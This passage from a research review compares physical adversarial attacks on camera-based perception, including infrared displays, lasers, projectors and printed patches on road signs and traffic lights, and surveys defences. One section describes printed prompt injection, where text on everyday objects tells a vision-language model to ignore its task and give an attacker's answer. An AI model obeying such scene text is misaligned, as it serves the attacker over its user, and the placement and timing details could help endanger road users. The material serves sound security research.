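Unlike a printed film, which can show only one pattern, the display that Kühr and colleagues introduced in June 2026 can change its pattern or switch it off remotely. It works like the spinning "hologram" fans that shops use for advertising. Blades carrying infrared LEDs rotate quickly in front of the sign, and the camera combines their light into a full circle or a set of wedges.

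The camera captures the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts for at least one full turn:

$$t_{exp} \geq \frac{1}{f_{rot}}$$

Here $t_{exp}$ is the exposure time and $f_{rot}$ is the number of turns per second. A display making 30 turns per second needs an exposure of 33 milliseconds, which the webcam in SLAP's calibration used at 120 lux. At 600 lux, the webcam's exposure was 9 milliseconds, so the display would have to make 111 turns per second. Kühr and colleagues did not test in bright daylight because the blades would have to spin extremely fast, and they present the attack as one for dawn or night. Striped flicker instead needs short exposures and disappears in long ones.

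The researchers chose where to place the display by pasting photographs of it onto many positions on a picture of the sign, varying the brightness, size and angle, and counting the resulting errors. They then filmed the real display for 30 seconds at a time with a camera that had no infrared filter. They counted any wrong label as a successful attack.

They tested 12 models on a stop sign. They also tested the seven models trained on German signs on a 30 km/h speed limit sign. The 12 models cover nine network designs, three of which appear twice with different training data. The table gives the share of frames in which each model misread or missed the stop sign when the 30-centimetre-wide display showed a full circle.

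| Model | Training data | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015) | German signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small (2022) | German signs | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base (2022) | German signs | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | German signs | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNeXt-101 (2017) | German signs | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
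| VGG-16 (2014) | German signs | 0% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-32 (2021) | German signs | 0% | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base (2022) | General photographs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | General photographs | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | General photographs | 8.3% | 71.9% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11 (2024) | General photographs | 0% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
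| Faster R-CNN (2015) | General photographs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers had optimised the position for the first two models. Both read the stop sign correctly in every frame when the LEDs were off but the blades were still spinning, so the display's light caused their errors rather than the hardware in front of the sign. The cause is less clear for the version of ResNet-50 trained on general photographs, which also made errors at 15 and 20 metres with the LEDs off.

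The most common wrong label was "no vehicles". On German roads, that sign is a plain white disc with a red border, and a bright circle in the middle of a red stop sign looks somewhat similar. The pattern's shape may therefore have partly made up for the lack of colour control.

### Failures up close and off position

At 5 metres, the circle never fooled eight of the 12 models on the stop sign. Glare may explain why the attack worked better from further away. The bright LEDs produce a halo in the picture that could cover a larger share of a small, distant sign. The night tests fit this explanation. The camera adjusted its exposure to the darkness, the glare grew, and the success rate at 5 metres against ConvNeXt small rose from 40.7% to 73.4%.

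A correct reading at 5 metres would come too late for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to stop, because the car covers that distance in less than 0.4 seconds. It could still apply a new speed limit.

The failures followed a different pattern on the speed limit sign. At 5 metres, the circle succeeded in only 3.3% of frames against ResNet-50 and 4.1% against ConvNeXt small, but in at least 98.5% against four of the five other models. At the same distance, a smaller display, 20 centimetres wide, succeeded in 98% of frames against ResNet-50 and 100% against ConvNeXt small. An attacker could not easily predict such differences without testing the particular model.

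The researchers also put the display outside the area that their simulation recommended. With the circle, success against ResNet-50 on the stop sign fell to 1.5% at 5 metres and 5.3% at 10 metres, but was still 85.8% at 15 metres and 100% at 20 metres. Against ConvNeXt small, success was no higher than 1.2% at distances up to 15 metres, but reached 63.0% at 20 metres. Placement therefore matters most at close range. From far away, a bright light almost anywhere on the sign may be enough to cause an error.

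Not every pattern worked better at night. With two wedges instead of a circle, success against ConvNeXt small on the stop sign fell from 97.0% indoors to 0.2% at night at 15 metres. Kühr and colleagues attribute this to an exposure too short for the display, but cameras normally use longer exposures at night. The wedges may instead have drifted slightly from turn to turn and blurred during a long exposure.

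For the moving test, they attached a 15-centimetre display to the speed limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it five times, starting 30 metres away and going no faster than 10 kilometres per hour. No model erred in every frame of a drive:

| Model trained on German signs | Lowest of five drives | Highest of five drives |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt small | 79.0% | 86.2% |
| ConvNeXt base | 23.1% | 60.5% |
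| ResNet-50 | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 92.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 74.4% | 98.2% |
| VGG-16 | 59.0% | 75.3% |
| ViT-32 | 72.8% | 94.9% |

These rates are more realistic than the stationary ones because they combine all distances and include the car's movement. The rates for a single model also vary widely between repeats of the same drive. The researchers report no drive with the LEDs off, so some of the errors could be mistakes the model would make on a distant sign without the attack.

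### What an infrared filter changes

Kühr and colleagues filmed the display with two versions of the same camera sensor, one with a filter that blocks near-infrared and one without. Without the filter, both main models misread the sign in every image. With it, the display's light disappeared from the picture, the attack's success rate fell to zero, and the models read the sign correctly with an average confidence of about 93%. The wedges and the circle gave the same result. The test covered only one sensor, but the filter removes the light before any network processes the image, so the protection should not depend on the model.

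Carmakers may still choose to leave the filter out. Infrared gives a camera more light at night, and Zimmer and colleagues note that it also helps detect lane markings. Filters also add cost, especially for a manufacturer that puts several cameras in each of hundreds of thousands of cars. Manufacturers rarely publish whether their cameras have filters, so it is hard to tell how many vehicles are exposed. Sato and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3 has no infrared filters on its cameras.

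Zimmer and colleagues also tried to protect the sign by covering it with an infrared-absorbing film, but the film made the sign much harder to recognise in ordinary light.

For cameras without filters, each team proposed software that looks for traces of its own attack:

- **False colour:** Kühr and colleagues look for overexposed areas with more very bright red and blue pixels around them than green ones. This detected 79% of attacks on the stop sign indoors and 99% at night, but only 55% of those with the 20-centimetre display. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 images without an attack.
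- **Extra shapes:** Zimmer and colleagues count the separate shapes on a sign, because their dark squares add many. For stationary cameras, this reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%. For a moving car, 25% of attacks still succeeded.
- **Laser grain:** Sato and colleagues look for speckle, the fine pattern of bright and dark spots that laser light forms on a rough surface. They detected 96% of attacks by day and 92% at night, with false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.7%.

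None of these methods is a general infrared detector. LED light, for example, does not produce the strong speckle that the third method needs. Zimmer and colleagues chose their threshold using the same images they tested it on, so their method may do worse on new roads. The colour method depends on how a particular sensor records infrared, and the near absence of false alarms comes from test scenes with little variety.

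### Infrared lights and motion estimation

Sign attacks try to change what a network recognises in a single picture. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) instead targets networks that estimate optical flow, which is how far each part of a picture has moved between frames. Software can use optical flow to track vehicles or avoid obstacles.

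Optical-flow methods generally assume that a point on an object keeps the same brightness as it moves. For small movements, this gives

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}\Delta x + \frac{\partial I}{\partial y}\Delta y + \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} = 0$$

where $I$ is brightness, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical movement, and the last term is the change in brightness over time at a fixed point in the picture. If an attacker makes the object brighter in one frame and darker in the next, the assumption no longer holds. The network may then report no motion, or motion in random directions.

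The researchers put nine infrared lights on a plastic plate and moved it along a track inside a dark box. A genetic algorithm tested light patterns on the real plate and kept those that disrupted the estimated motion most. This search was too slow for a moving target, so they used its results to train a small network that chooses each new pattern based on the previous one.

They tested the attack on PWC-Net (2018) and RAFT (2020), with the camera 30 to 120 centimetres from the plate. One of their scores approaches 1 as the network reports less motion. In the main tests, it ranged from about 0.84 to 0.93 under attack, but RAFT's scores were already high without an attack, between 0.81 and 0.90, probably because most of the picture was a still background. With RAFT set to refine its estimate 12 times, for example, the attack raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92.

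The lights disrupted the motion estimates, but the scores do not measure how often a tracking system would lose the object. The researchers did not connect the networks to a tracker or test a real vehicle. The attack's score against RAFT fell from 0.93 to 0.84 as the plate's speed rose from 6 to 33 centimetres per second. The attack also became harder in the brightest light, where the infrared made up a smaller share of the total.

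## How stable light attacks are compared with patches

Researchers often describe light-based attacks as stealthier than printed patches but less robust. The first version of the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gave light four stars for stealth and two for robustness, and patches three stars for each. Optics supports part of this ranking, because a patch keeps most of its contrast in bright light and a projected pattern does not. But patches often fail too. In a test of printed attacks on four commercial car models, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect.

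### What the ratings measure

The stars are the researchers' own judgements, and those for light are based on few attacks. The survey's overview lists five: SLAP, OPAD, AdvLB, a projector attack on face recognition, and the cardboard shadow on a speed limit sign. The shadow works best in strong sun, unlike the other four. The survey lists no infrared attacks here and puts the flickering lamp of Sayles and colleagues in a separate category for cameras.

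In a later version, which covers attacks up to 2023, Wei and colleagues replaced the stars with scores from 0 to 1, and the gap nearly disappeared. The nine light-based attacks in the score tables average 0.56 for robustness and 0.40 for stealth, compared with 0.59 and 0.45 for the 16 patches.

The robustness score counts how many of six conditions an attack's designers tried to handle: other models, lighting, background, distance, viewing angle and rotation. It therefore doesn't show which kind of attack holds up better. SLAP gets the full 1.00, although it lost most of its effect on three of four networks at 600 lux.

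Volunteers rated the stealth of the attacks from pictures, on a five-point scale. The score leaves out brevity, SLAP's main form of stealth, because a picture can't show that an attacker can switch a lamp off. SLAP scores 0.20. SPAA, which was designed to keep the visible change small, also scores 0.20, and AdvLB's laser beam scores 0.80.

### The two kinds of attack, factor by factor

A single rating hides the fact that different light-based attacks fail for different reasons. The table compares them with patches on nine factors.

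| Factor | Printed patch | Light-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available colours | Any printable colour, including black | Can only add light; infrared gives roughly one tint per camera |
| Ambient light | Contrast stays roughly constant, but the patch needs some light | Contrast usually falls as ambient light rises |
| Surface | Covers the paint, but can produce glare | Paint filters the light, unless the attacker aims at the lens |
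| Viewpoint | Looks smaller from afar and narrower from the side | The same for light on an object; lens ghosts also move with the camera |
| Exposure | Matters little unless the picture is too bright, too dark or blurred | Stripes need short exposures; a rotating display needs long ones |
| Timing | None needed | None for steady light; stripes that must stay in place need it |
| Aim | Only when attaching the patch | Continuous if the target is a moving camera |
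| Power | None | Needed throughout, and more of it in bright light or at long range |
| Persistence over frames | The same pattern stays in every frame | Drift or poor aim can interrupt it, but the attacker can change the pattern |

Most rows favour the patch, but an attacker can adjust light during an attack. Wei and colleagues, a different group from the one that awarded the stars, note in their survey that a printed patch is hard to update. A single print has to work at every distance and in all weather. An attacker with a projector can instead compute a different pattern for each light level, as the SLAP researchers did.

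### Why a patch keeps its contrast

A patch and the object behind it normally receive the same ambient light, $A$. If the patch reflects a share $\rho_p$ of that light and the object a share $\rho_o$, the ratio of their brightness is

$$\frac{\rho_p A}{\rho_o A} = \frac{\rho_p}{\rho_o}$$

Changes in ambient light $A$ or exposure time scale the brightness of a patch and its surroundings by the same factor, so the contrast ratio between them stays the same. A projector's light does not grow with $A$, so its contrast fades as the ambient light gets brighter.

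The cancellation is only approximate in practice. White paint that reflects 80% of the incoming light looks 16 times as bright as a black sticker that reflects 5%, but if glare adds another 10% of that light to both, the ratio drops to 6. A tree's shadow may cover the patch but not the rest of the sign. Very bright or dark scenes can also fall outside the range that the camera records. At night, a patch depends on headlights or street lamps, whereas a projector supplies its own light.

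The argument also assumes that the target reflects light rather than producing its own. This is not true of traffic lights, and *Fool the Stoplight* found that the weather strongly affected its printed patches.

### Patches under traffic lights

The study, published in June 2025, tested patches placed directly under traffic lights to make a red light register as green. A research car drove itself towards real traffic lights on a closed test site in Karlsruhe, Germany. Its software ran the detector YOLOv8 (2023) on two camera streams and combined the results with a detailed map and with earlier frames.

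Under a bright, clear sky, the patches only slightly lowered the software's confidence and never changed the label. Under an overcast sky, they sometimes changed it from red to green. The researchers give no success rate for these drives. The weather may matter because daylight brightens the patch but not the lamp above it, which changes their relative brightness, but the researchers did not test this.

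The attack's effect also depended on distance. At medium range, the software identified the red light as green, and the car kept its speed. Closer than 7 metres, the software sometimes switched between red and green, so the car alternated between driving on and braking hard. Closer than 2 metres, the software always recognised the red light, but too late for the car to stop before the line.

The attack also needed a large patch. The largest of the three sizes tried on the site, 80 centimetres square, worked best. At intersections with several traffic lights, a patch under one light had no effect because the software relied on the others.

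### Patches around the edge of a sign

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to make patches less noticeable by confining them to a thin ring along the edge of a traffic sign. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average and leaves the number or symbol in the middle visible. A neural network generates the ring's pattern, with penalties for colours and textures that differ from the sign's.

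On image files, the highest success rates ranged from 80.1% to 92.0% across four classifiers, with any wrong label counting as a success. The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, from straight ahead and from 15 degrees to either side. GTSRB-CNN, the network for which they had computed the patterns, misread 78.3% of the photographs. The other three networks misread fewer:

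- ResNet-50 (2015) misread 51.7%.
- ResNet-18 (2015) misread 46.7%.
- MobileNetV3 (2019) misread 43.3%.

All four networks had correctly read the matching photographs of unaltered signs, so the patterns probably caused these errors. But the distances were short. A sign as wide as an A4 sheet looks as large at 1.5 metres as a 60-centimetre sign does at about 4.3 metres. Even over this range, the success rate fell between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A wider ring worked better but covered more of the sign, so this attack also involves a trade-off between stealth and effect.

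### Printed instructions for vision-language models

Models that process both images and text can read writing in a scene and sometimes follow it as if it were a command from the user. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) printed instructions on everyday objects such as paper bags and posters. The text addressed the model by its assigned name and told it to ignore its task and give a particular answer. The attacker didn't need access to the model or knowledge of the user's question.

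The researchers tested six models, all now old, on a small camera-equipped vehicle: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 (90 billion parameters) and two early Gemini models. An attempt counted as a success if the model's answer contained the word the attacker wanted. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the models.

| Condition | Favourable setting | Unfavourable setting |
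|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Day: 61–100% | Night: 55–97% |
| Distance | 1 metre: 81–99% | 5 metres: 5–36% |
| Viewing angle | Straight ahead: 67–99% | 60 degrees: 3–31% |
| Blur from rough ground | Clear: 67–99% | Blurred: 25–55% |

No model's success rate fell by more than 11 percentage points between day and night. This fits the contrast argument, although the study gives no lux levels and the night scene still had some light. Distance and angle had much larger effects. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint, which is true up to 20 degrees but not at 60.

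Part of the decline with distance comes from the size of the print. Ten volunteers rated how readable the text was in the camera's pictures, and the score fell from 5 out of 5 at 1 metre to 2 at 5 metres. Larger letters would extend the range but also be easier for passers-by to notice.

### Printed attacks on commercial cars

The tests above used models or software that the researchers had chosen. In a study at the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang and colleagues tested printed attacks on four recent car models with built-in sign recognition. They used three published attacks meant to hide signs: RP2, developed by Eykholt and colleagues, and the later SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They reproduced all three because the original code was not public.

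The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so they computed each patch on two public detectors, YOLOv5 (2020) and Faster R-CNN (2015). They placed a stop sign or a 25-mph speed limit sign on a rooftop car park and drove towards it at 5 mph. The cars differed in which signs they could recognise, which left 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car. The researchers tested each combination three times.

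Two combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both successes made the same car miss the stop sign, though it still recognised the speed limit sign under every attack. Three runs are few, since an attack that works half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight, but the overall pattern is still clear.

Success on research models did not reliably predict success on the cars. FTE fooled unfamiliar models in 89.8% of cases in its original study but failed on all four cars. RP2's original success rate was only 18.9%, yet one version of it was among the two successes on the cars. The average success rate for the three attacks fell from 51.6% in the original studies to 6.7% on the cars.

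The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, when SLAP's projector would have brightened a sign by only about 3%. The patches kept most of their contrast and still failed, so stable contrast alone does not make an attack reliable.

An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports the more alarming result that specially designed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. But it covered only one system of its time, and the results of Wang and colleagues show that an attack's success on one car may predict little about its success on another.

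### From single frames to a whole approach

One likely reason for the low success rate is that the cars store signs in memory. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one second, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory.

The researchers estimate the chance of hiding a sign from such a car for a whole approach as

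$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from which the software can normally detect the sign, divided into $n$ equal stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. The car travels at speed $v$, and the software needs a time $t$ to register a sign. The exponent is the number of chances to register the sign in each stretch. Because the formula multiplies the terms for all the stretches, a low success rate in one stretch can ruin the attack even if the average over all frames is high.

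They applied this formula to new outdoor measurements with a printed stop sign. Each attack had full access to the detector it was tested on: YOLOv2 (2016) for RP2, YOLOv3 (2018) for SIB and YOLOv5 for FTE.

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
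| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| **Average over frames** | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| **Whole approach (estimate)** | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in almost all frames beyond 20 metres but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At 30 miles per hour, the formula gives a 15% chance of hiding the sign throughout if the software needs one second to register it, and 2% if it needs half a second. The table's estimate of 6.6% is an average over several speeds and registration times.

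Memory helps attacks that create false signs, as one version of SIB does. In individual frames, this version succeeded less often than the hiding version, but over a whole approach its estimated success rate was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. Against six detectors the attack was not designed for, the estimates were 64.2% for creating false signs and 12.4% for hiding.

The same formula applies to light-based attacks. During SLAP's 3-to-4-second drive near sunset, one detector missed the sign in 77% of frames. If the software needs one second to register a sign, the formula gives at most a 35% to 46% chance of hiding it for the whole drive. The chance would be lower if the detections were concentrated in one part of the drive. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, so memory would not have helped them.

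### Where light-based attacks hold up well

Under favourable conditions, some light-based attacks are more consistent than the patches in the table above. SLAP in dim light, the infrared laser spot on a white speed limit sign and the 2026 rotating display each fooled at least one network in nearly every frame. L-HAWK, which combines a patch with a laser, hid signs almost as reliably.

An attacker can also adjust the light as the distance changes, as Sun and colleagues did with their adaptive laser beam. RP2 used a fixed pattern, so an attacker could not adjust it when the success rate fell at close range.

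These results cover a narrow range of lighting. L-HAWK's light-level tests went up to 2,237 lux, less than a tenth of the light in the commercial-car tests, and the researchers did not test the rotating display in bright daylight. A few optical attacks work in sunlight, such as the cardboard shadow and the mirror that reflects coloured sunlight, but they use the sun as their light source. Light-based attacks can therefore be very reliable in the conditions they were designed for, but most work in a much narrower range of lighting than printed patches do.

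### Why percentages from different studies do not compare

RP2's results show how much a measured success rate depends on the test. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of frames in the original video test against a small classifier, but in the later test against YOLOv2 it succeeded in 56.8% of frames and an estimated 6.6% of whole approaches.

Wang and colleagues tested their reproductions of the three attacks with the same kind of model and at the same distances as the original studies. The success rates for RP2 and FTE were within 3 percentage points of the published rates, but SIB succeeded in 84.5% of cases instead of 60.5%. A difference of 24 points between a light-based attack in one study and a patch in another may therefore come from details of the set-up.

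Studies also measure different things. Ji and colleagues count photographs with any wrong label, and Ling and colleagues count answers that contain a particular word. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports how long a person with a printed patch on the chest stayed undetected as a car approached. Readers cannot convert that time into a share of frames without knowing how long the whole approach lasted.

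A larger patch or a stronger lamp usually works better but is easier to see, so a study can raise its success rate by using a more obvious attack. Few studies measure how many people would notice the attack, and studies that measure visible change use different scales.

### A test that could settle the question

A fair comparison would test both kinds of attack on the same full-size stop sign, with the same cameras, models and aim, such as hiding the sign. The teams designing the attacks would have the same access to the models and the same number of trial photographs. The test would include some models that neither team had used to design its attack, and at least one complete system that remembers signs.

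A car would then approach from about 50 metres at normal speeds, at measured light levels from about 100 lux at dusk to at least 25,000 lux in full sun. The researchers would test five versions of the sign in random order:

1. the bare sign
2. the sign with the adversarial patch
3. the sign with a meaningless sticker of the same size
4. the sign under the attacker's patterned light
5. the sign under the same amount of unpatterned light

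The third and fifth versions would show how much of the effect comes from covering or lighting the sign and how much from the pattern itself.

To compare the attacks at equal stealth, researchers would ask volunteers who did not know the test's purpose to watch the sign from the roadside and from passing cars. They would adjust the size of the patch and the strength of the lamp until each attack made the same share of volunteers notice something odd. They would also record how many people noticed something odd about the sign after the attack, when the lamp was off but the patch remained.

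The results should include the share of frames at each distance in which the system missed the sign, and the share of complete approaches in which it never registered the sign. About 60 approaches for each version and light level would usually be enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 70% one. If the patch worked as well at noon as at dusk but the projected pattern faded, the lower robustness rating for light attacks would be justified, at least for changes in ambient light. If both failed equally on unfamiliar models, the attacker's knowledge of the target would matter more than the choice between print and light.

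## Defences and what they cost

A designer can try to stop a light-based attack by changing the camera, training the model to resist it, screening each image for interference, or comparing the image with earlier frames, other sensors or a map. Most published defences address one kind of light and do little against the rest. Researchers have tested few of them against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

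### Changing the shutter

A global shutter removes the stripes that flickering lamps and pulsed lasers produce. All rows collect light during the same interval, so each flash exposes them for the same length of time. A flickering lamp can then change only the object's overall brightness or tint from one frame to the next. A laser aimed at the lens can still blind the camera. The one global-shutter camera that Köhler and colleagues tested showed no stripes. Guo and colleagues also recommend global shutters against GhostStripe, but they did not test one and warn of extra costs for camera makers and carmakers.

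Yan and colleagues suggest changing the rolling shutter so that the sensor either exposes its rows in random order or keeps the usual order but starts at a random row in each frame.

Suppose a laser pulse reaches 60 of a picture's 1,000 rows. If the camera reads the rows in the usual order, those 60 form a solid band that can cover a traffic light 50 rows high. If it reads them in random order, they are scattered across the picture, and only about three cross the traffic light. Yan and colleagues simulated this on images, and the stripe broke up as expected. They conclude that the attack would fail, but they report no recognition results for the scattered images. The scattered rows would also resemble the narrow stripes that Köhler and colleagues used to hide objects, so a random order might stop a red light from looking green but still make the detector miss the light.

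Neither team tested the random starting row, which would move the stripe to a new place in each frame. If the stripe covered the traffic light in one frame out of ten, it would cover it in three consecutive frames only one time in a thousand. That would disrupt attacks that need a stable wrong label, such as GhostStripe, but not the attack by Köhler and colleagues, whose stripes already land in random places.

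Both changes would probably damage pictures of moving objects. With a random order, neighbouring rows could be exposed up to about 20 milliseconds apart, which would give a passing car ragged edges. A random starting row would leave a single break in the picture, where the last row exposed meets the first. Neither study measures the effect on ordinary recognition.

A longer exposure also weakens the stripes and needs no new sensor. An exposure of 1/250 of a second is too long for GhostStripe's targeted version to work, but the classifier still often misread the sign at short range. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves almost 6 centimetres in that time, so nearby objects blur. Longer exposures also help attacks that use the rotating infrared display.

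None of these changes affects steady visible light from a projector or a laser pointer. A filter can block infrared before it reaches the sensor, though this reduces night vision. But no filter can remove an attacker's visible light without also removing light that the camera needs.

### SLAP's defence trials

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to a model's training data. Lovisotto and colleagues used it to train new versions of the two sign classifiers that SLAP had fooled. They made the altered images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error:

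$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the model's error and $\epsilon$ the size of the shift. The changes were digital, so the classifiers did not train on any projections.

The researchers also tried input randomisation, which randomly resizes and pads each picture before classification to try to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. They ran both defences on their indoor videos. The table shows the share of frames in which each classifier failed to recognise the stop sign.

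| Ambient light (lux) | Gtsrb-CNN: no defence | Gtsrb-CNN: adversarial training | Gtsrb-CNN: randomisation | Lisa-CNN: no defence | Lisa-CNN: adversarial training | Lisa-CNN: randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.96% | 20.23% | 99.55% | 100.00% | 0.06% | 100.00% |
| 180 | 90.53% | 23.57% | 90.02% | 99.95% | 0.88% | 99.90% |
| 300 | 56.51% | 48.18% | 86.78% | 99.81% | 0.00% | 99.98% |
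| 440 | 56.34% | 40.24% | 82.96% | 98.44% | 0.59% | 99.95% |
| 600 | 12.79% | 10.91% | 51.37% | 69.05% | 0.04% | 95.71% |

Adversarial training appears to work well and only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary test images, from 98.47% to 98.08% for Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.9% to 95.55% for Lisa-CNN. It does not slow the classifier down.

However, the improvement probably came from the retraining itself rather than from the altered images. In the same study, the researchers also retrained both classifiers from scratch without altered images, and these versions recognised the sign in every frame, under every pattern and at every light level. In the same set of tests, the adversarially trained Gtsrb-CNN still missed the sign in 16.1% of frames at 120 lux. The patterns were designed for the original classifiers, and retraining changes a classifier's weights, so a pattern tuned to the old weights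 may no longer work.

An attacker with access to the new classifier could compute a new pattern for it. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, so the trials do not show how well adversarial training protects against an attacker who adapts.

Input randomisation failed to stop SLAP in dim light because the attack already optimises its patterns for many sizes and viewing angles. In brighter light, the defence made the classifiers perform much worse. The researchers suspect that the classifiers' original training images were not varied enough to prepare them for the resizing.

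Guo and colleagues propose, but did not try, training on pictures that contain real attack stripes. This would match the threat more closely, but it would require many such pictures and might reduce accuracy in normal conditions.

### Training robots to cope with spotlights

A model can also become robust to lighting changes by ignoring information it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (July 2026) shows this in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements.

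The study's attack, FLARE, uses one spotlight described by six numbers: three for colour and one each for intensity, height and beam angle. A search program tries different settings in a simulator and favours those that make the task fail and push the arm furthest from its normal path. The search needs no access to the model's internals.

In normal light, SmolVLA, a small open model, completed 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% of attempts on three sets of simulated tasks. Spotlights with random settings cut these rates to 15.4%, 7.8% and 22.4%, and the optimised spotlight cut them all to zero. Most of the damage therefore required no optimisation. The simulator's shadows and reflections were switched off during training but on during all the tests, which may have made the model more fragile.

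The researchers then trained a second version on images with random changes to colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The hue could shift anywhere on the colour wheel. This naive augmentation restored success under the optimised spotlight to 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2%, close to the rates in normal light.

The drawback is that the augmented model learned to rely on shape and position instead of colour. In a test with greyscale images, the original model almost always failed, but the augmented one did about as well as before, with success rates of 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8%. Shape and position were enough for most of the simulated tasks.

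ChromaGuard, the study's own defence, varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness during training but leaves hue unchanged. The researchers compared the three versions of SmolVLA on a real robot arm. The first task was to put a red ball into a black bin, and the second was to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. The table gives success rates over 40 trials for the first task and 80 for the second.

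| Training | Red ball into bin: normal light | Red ball into bin: spotlight | Choose red or blue: normal light | Choose red or blue: spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Naive augmentation | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With naive augmentation, the arm's choice between red and blue balls was about as accurate as chance. Picking the wrong colour accounted for 90% of its failures in normal light.

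ChromaGuard did not noticeably increase the computation needed for training. It helped a second model, π0.5, much less than the first. On the colour task, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of trials in normal light and 55.0% under the spotlight. It often picked the wrong colour even without augmentation, which the researchers attribute to its earlier training.

In a harder test, SmolVLA had to choose between red and pink balls. ChromaGuard reached 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under attack, and every failure under attack involved the wrong colour. This is consistent with a gap in the training, which does not prepare the model for the hue shifts that a coloured spotlight can cause. The spotlight stayed the same throughout each task, so the results do not cover light that flickers or responds to the robot.

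### Searching for a small decisive region

SentiNet, a defence against printed patches, assumes that a small part of the picture causes the error. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the region that most influenced the classifier's decision.
2. It pastes that region onto other, clean pictures and counts how many of them the classifier now gives the suspect label.
3. It fills the same region with a meaningless pattern and measures the classifier's confidence, to check whether merely covering that area would cause errors.

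A patch stands out to SentiNet because it changes the labels of most pictures it is pasted onto, while a meaningless pattern of the same size does little harm. Lovisotto and colleagues used 100 ordinary sign pictures to set the normal range for SentiNet's two scores, then tested frames with SLAP's projections. SentiNet missed 93% to 100% of these frames, depending on the classifier, the light level and the meaningless pattern used.

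SLAP evades SentiNet because its light covers the whole sign. The error depends on the altered colours combined with the sign's own shape and lettering, so no small region causes it alone. A region large enough to include most of the pattern also covers much of any picture SentiNet pastes it onto. A meaningless pattern of that size would disturb the classifier too, so SentiNet's two scores resemble those of an ordinary picture.

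A small laser spot resembles a patch more than a projection does, so SentiNet might detect it more often, but the trials included only projections. The method is also slow because, with 100 clean pictures, steps 2 and 3 require about 200 extra classifications for each suspect image.

### Detectors for stripes and projected signs

A defence that detects only one kind of light can require much less computation. Köhler and colleagues added a small branch to the first layer of an object detector, where the network picks out simple features such as edges. The branch detects whether the frame contains laser stripes. Across four versions of the object detector, it classified 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames correctly, and any effect on running time was too small to measure reliably.

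One version of the detector had no false alarms and the others had 9 to 11. If half of the test frames were clean, 10 false alarms would mean one in 178 clean frames, or about one every six seconds at 30 frames per second. Software could require several alarms in a row before reacting. The test frames combined ordinary driving videos with stripes recorded by a single camera, so accuracy may be lower with other cameras or when LED lamps cause harmless bars. Like the infrared checks described earlier, this detector looks for traces of one particular attack.

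Phantoms need a different check, because the false sign in the picture looks like a correct one. GhostBusters, which Nassi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses four small networks to examine each sign that the main detector finds:

- **Context:** whether a sign would make sense in that place
- **Surface:** whether bricks or leaves show through it
- **Light:** whether it is unusually bright
- **Depth:** whether it moves relative to its background as the car drives past

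In GhostBusters, a fifth network combines the findings of the other four. The system caught 99.4% of the projected signs in its test with no false alarms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. GhostBusters took 1.2 milliseconds per sign.

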